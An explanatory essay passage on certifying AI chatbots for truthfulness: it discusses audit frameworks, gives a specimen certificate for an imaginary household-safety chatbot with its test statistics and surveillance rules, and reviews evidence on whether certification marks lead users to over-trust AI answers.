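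In July, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI) published a draft framework for auditing AI systems. *A5* (2026), by the German security company usd, explains that the framework's first criteria are a baseline for every technology and application. A limit on false answers would hardly fit among them, because it makes no sense for a system that sorts photographs.

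*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, proposes a more detailed approach that divides applications into three types: chatbots whose replies go straight to a person, systems that generate something another program uses (such as code), and systems in which the model chooses what to do next. A false statement has different consequences in each. For example, a person may notice an odd reply, but a program will usually run the code it receives.

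Their scheme links the property being certified to the part of the application that should have it and to the evidence an assessor must collect. They represent these links as a hypergraph, a network in which one connection can join more than two points. They tried it on an application that assesses the security of cloud systems. The scheme is meant for "non-functional" properties such as security, privacy and robustness. They treat accuracy as functional, so the scheme doesn't certify truthfulness either.

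Bena and colleagues also note that free-form text is hard to mark right or wrong, so researchers have replaced accuracy with qualities such as coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A reply can have all four and still be false, as in "Smoke alarms last 20 years, so yours is good until 2040." A certificate that listed these qualities under "accuracy" would mislead anyone who didn't read the definitions.

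### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for an imaginary chatbot that gives advice about household safety and declines other subjects. The result comes from the worked example, in which people confirmed that 65 of the 84 flagged answers were false.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | HomeHelp 3.1, the public app and website |
| Configuration | Model files, system prompt and filters with the hashes in the register; web search off; standard reasoning setting |
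| Property | Truthfulness in the narrow sense; not honesty, and not whether true statements mislead |
| Subjects and languages | Household safety in the UK; English only |
| Type of question | Single short questions with a settled answer; not long conversations |
| Metric | False answers as a share of all questions |
| Limit | 5% |
| Test | 2,000 new questions on 100 topics, 9–13 November 2026; first registered attempt |
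| Result | 3.6% false, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 4.65%; the model answered 88% of the questions |
| Decision rule | Pass if the upper bound is no higher than the limit |
| Laboratory | Accredited for this procedure; assigned at random and paid from a levy |
| Surveillance | 500 new questions a month through ordinary accounts; 28 or more false answers lead to a second test of 2,000. Each year, a check of 1,000 real answers within the scope, with a limit of 6.1% |
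| Expiry | 13 November 2027, or earlier if the developer makes a change outside the approved plan |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Failing the second test or the check on real answers; an undeclared change; withholding complaints or records; using the mark for another product or subject |
| Public register | Every application, result, suspension and withdrawal, including those of past versions |

A reader can use the share of questions answered to work out that about 4.1% of the chatbot's answers were false. The expiry date matters even if the developer changes nothing, because the chatbot can't search the web, so its knowledge goes out of date. If one answer in a thousand becomes false each month as rules and products change, the share of all questions answered falsely rises from 3.6% to 5% in about 16 months.

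Most users won't read this table before asking a safety question, so the mark itself needs a short version that fits on a screen. It could read, "Household safety questions in English: about 4 in 100 answers false. Tested November 2026." A link beside it could open the register, just as the QR code on the EU's new energy labels opens a public database of products.

A badge reading "truthful AI" takes up less room, but it would be misleading even if the certificate behind it were perfect. It leaves out everything a user needs. It covers every subject, language and future version, and it suggests that the chatbot doesn't make false statements. The chatbot in the specimen passed its test comfortably, yet a user who asks 20 questions like those in the test has about a 52% chance of getting at least one false answer, if the errors are independent. Many people would also take "truthful" to mean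 that the chatbot is honest, which nobody has tested.

### Whether any mark makes people trust too much

Careful wording may not help, because people may respond to the mark and ignore the words. There is some evidence for this. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI in imagined situations. A label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Since the AI was hypothetical, the label raised trust without any evidence that the AI was accurate. The survey measured what people said they would do, so the effect on someone using a familiar chatbot could be smaller.

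A mark could lead people to check fewer answers, even on subjects the certificate doesn't cover. Suppose that a chatbot without a mark gives false answers to 8% of questions, and that users check 30% of its answers and catch every false one they check. They then believe 8% × 0.70 = 5.6 false answers per 100 questions. Suppose that with a mark they check only 10%. If certification has reduced the rate of false answers to 4% on a subject within its scope, such as ladders, they believe 4% × 0.90 = 3.6 per 100, so the mark has helped. But on a subject outside the scope, such as medicines, where the rate is still 8%, they believe 8% × 0.90 = 7.2 per 100, so the mark has harmed them.

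The usual reply is that people already see worse claims. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised the product to hospitals with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a figure that had no certifier's mark. The Attorney General's office concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, which the company disputed. The settlement requires the company to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. By the rule for rare falsehoods, supporting the advertised rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent answers without a severe hallucination.

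This reply is a good argument against banning marks, since developers would still describe their own products as accurate and trustworthy. It doesn't justify a careless mark, because people have more reason to believe an independent body than an advertisement. There is also evidence that certification can be useful. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which companies certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, were more likely to have the practices it requires, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, and greener companies may be more likely to apply for certification.

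Given this arithmetic, the mark should probably appear only next to answers within the certified scope. The software would sometimes misjudge whether an answer is in scope, so the laboratory would have to test that too. The certifier should also try the mark on users before adopting it. EU law requires the Commission to test energy labels on representative groups of consumers. The certifier could show the mark to several hundred people and ask whether it covers medicines, whether it means that every answer is true, and whether they would still check an answer about wiring a plug. If many misunderstand the mark, the certifier should redesign it.
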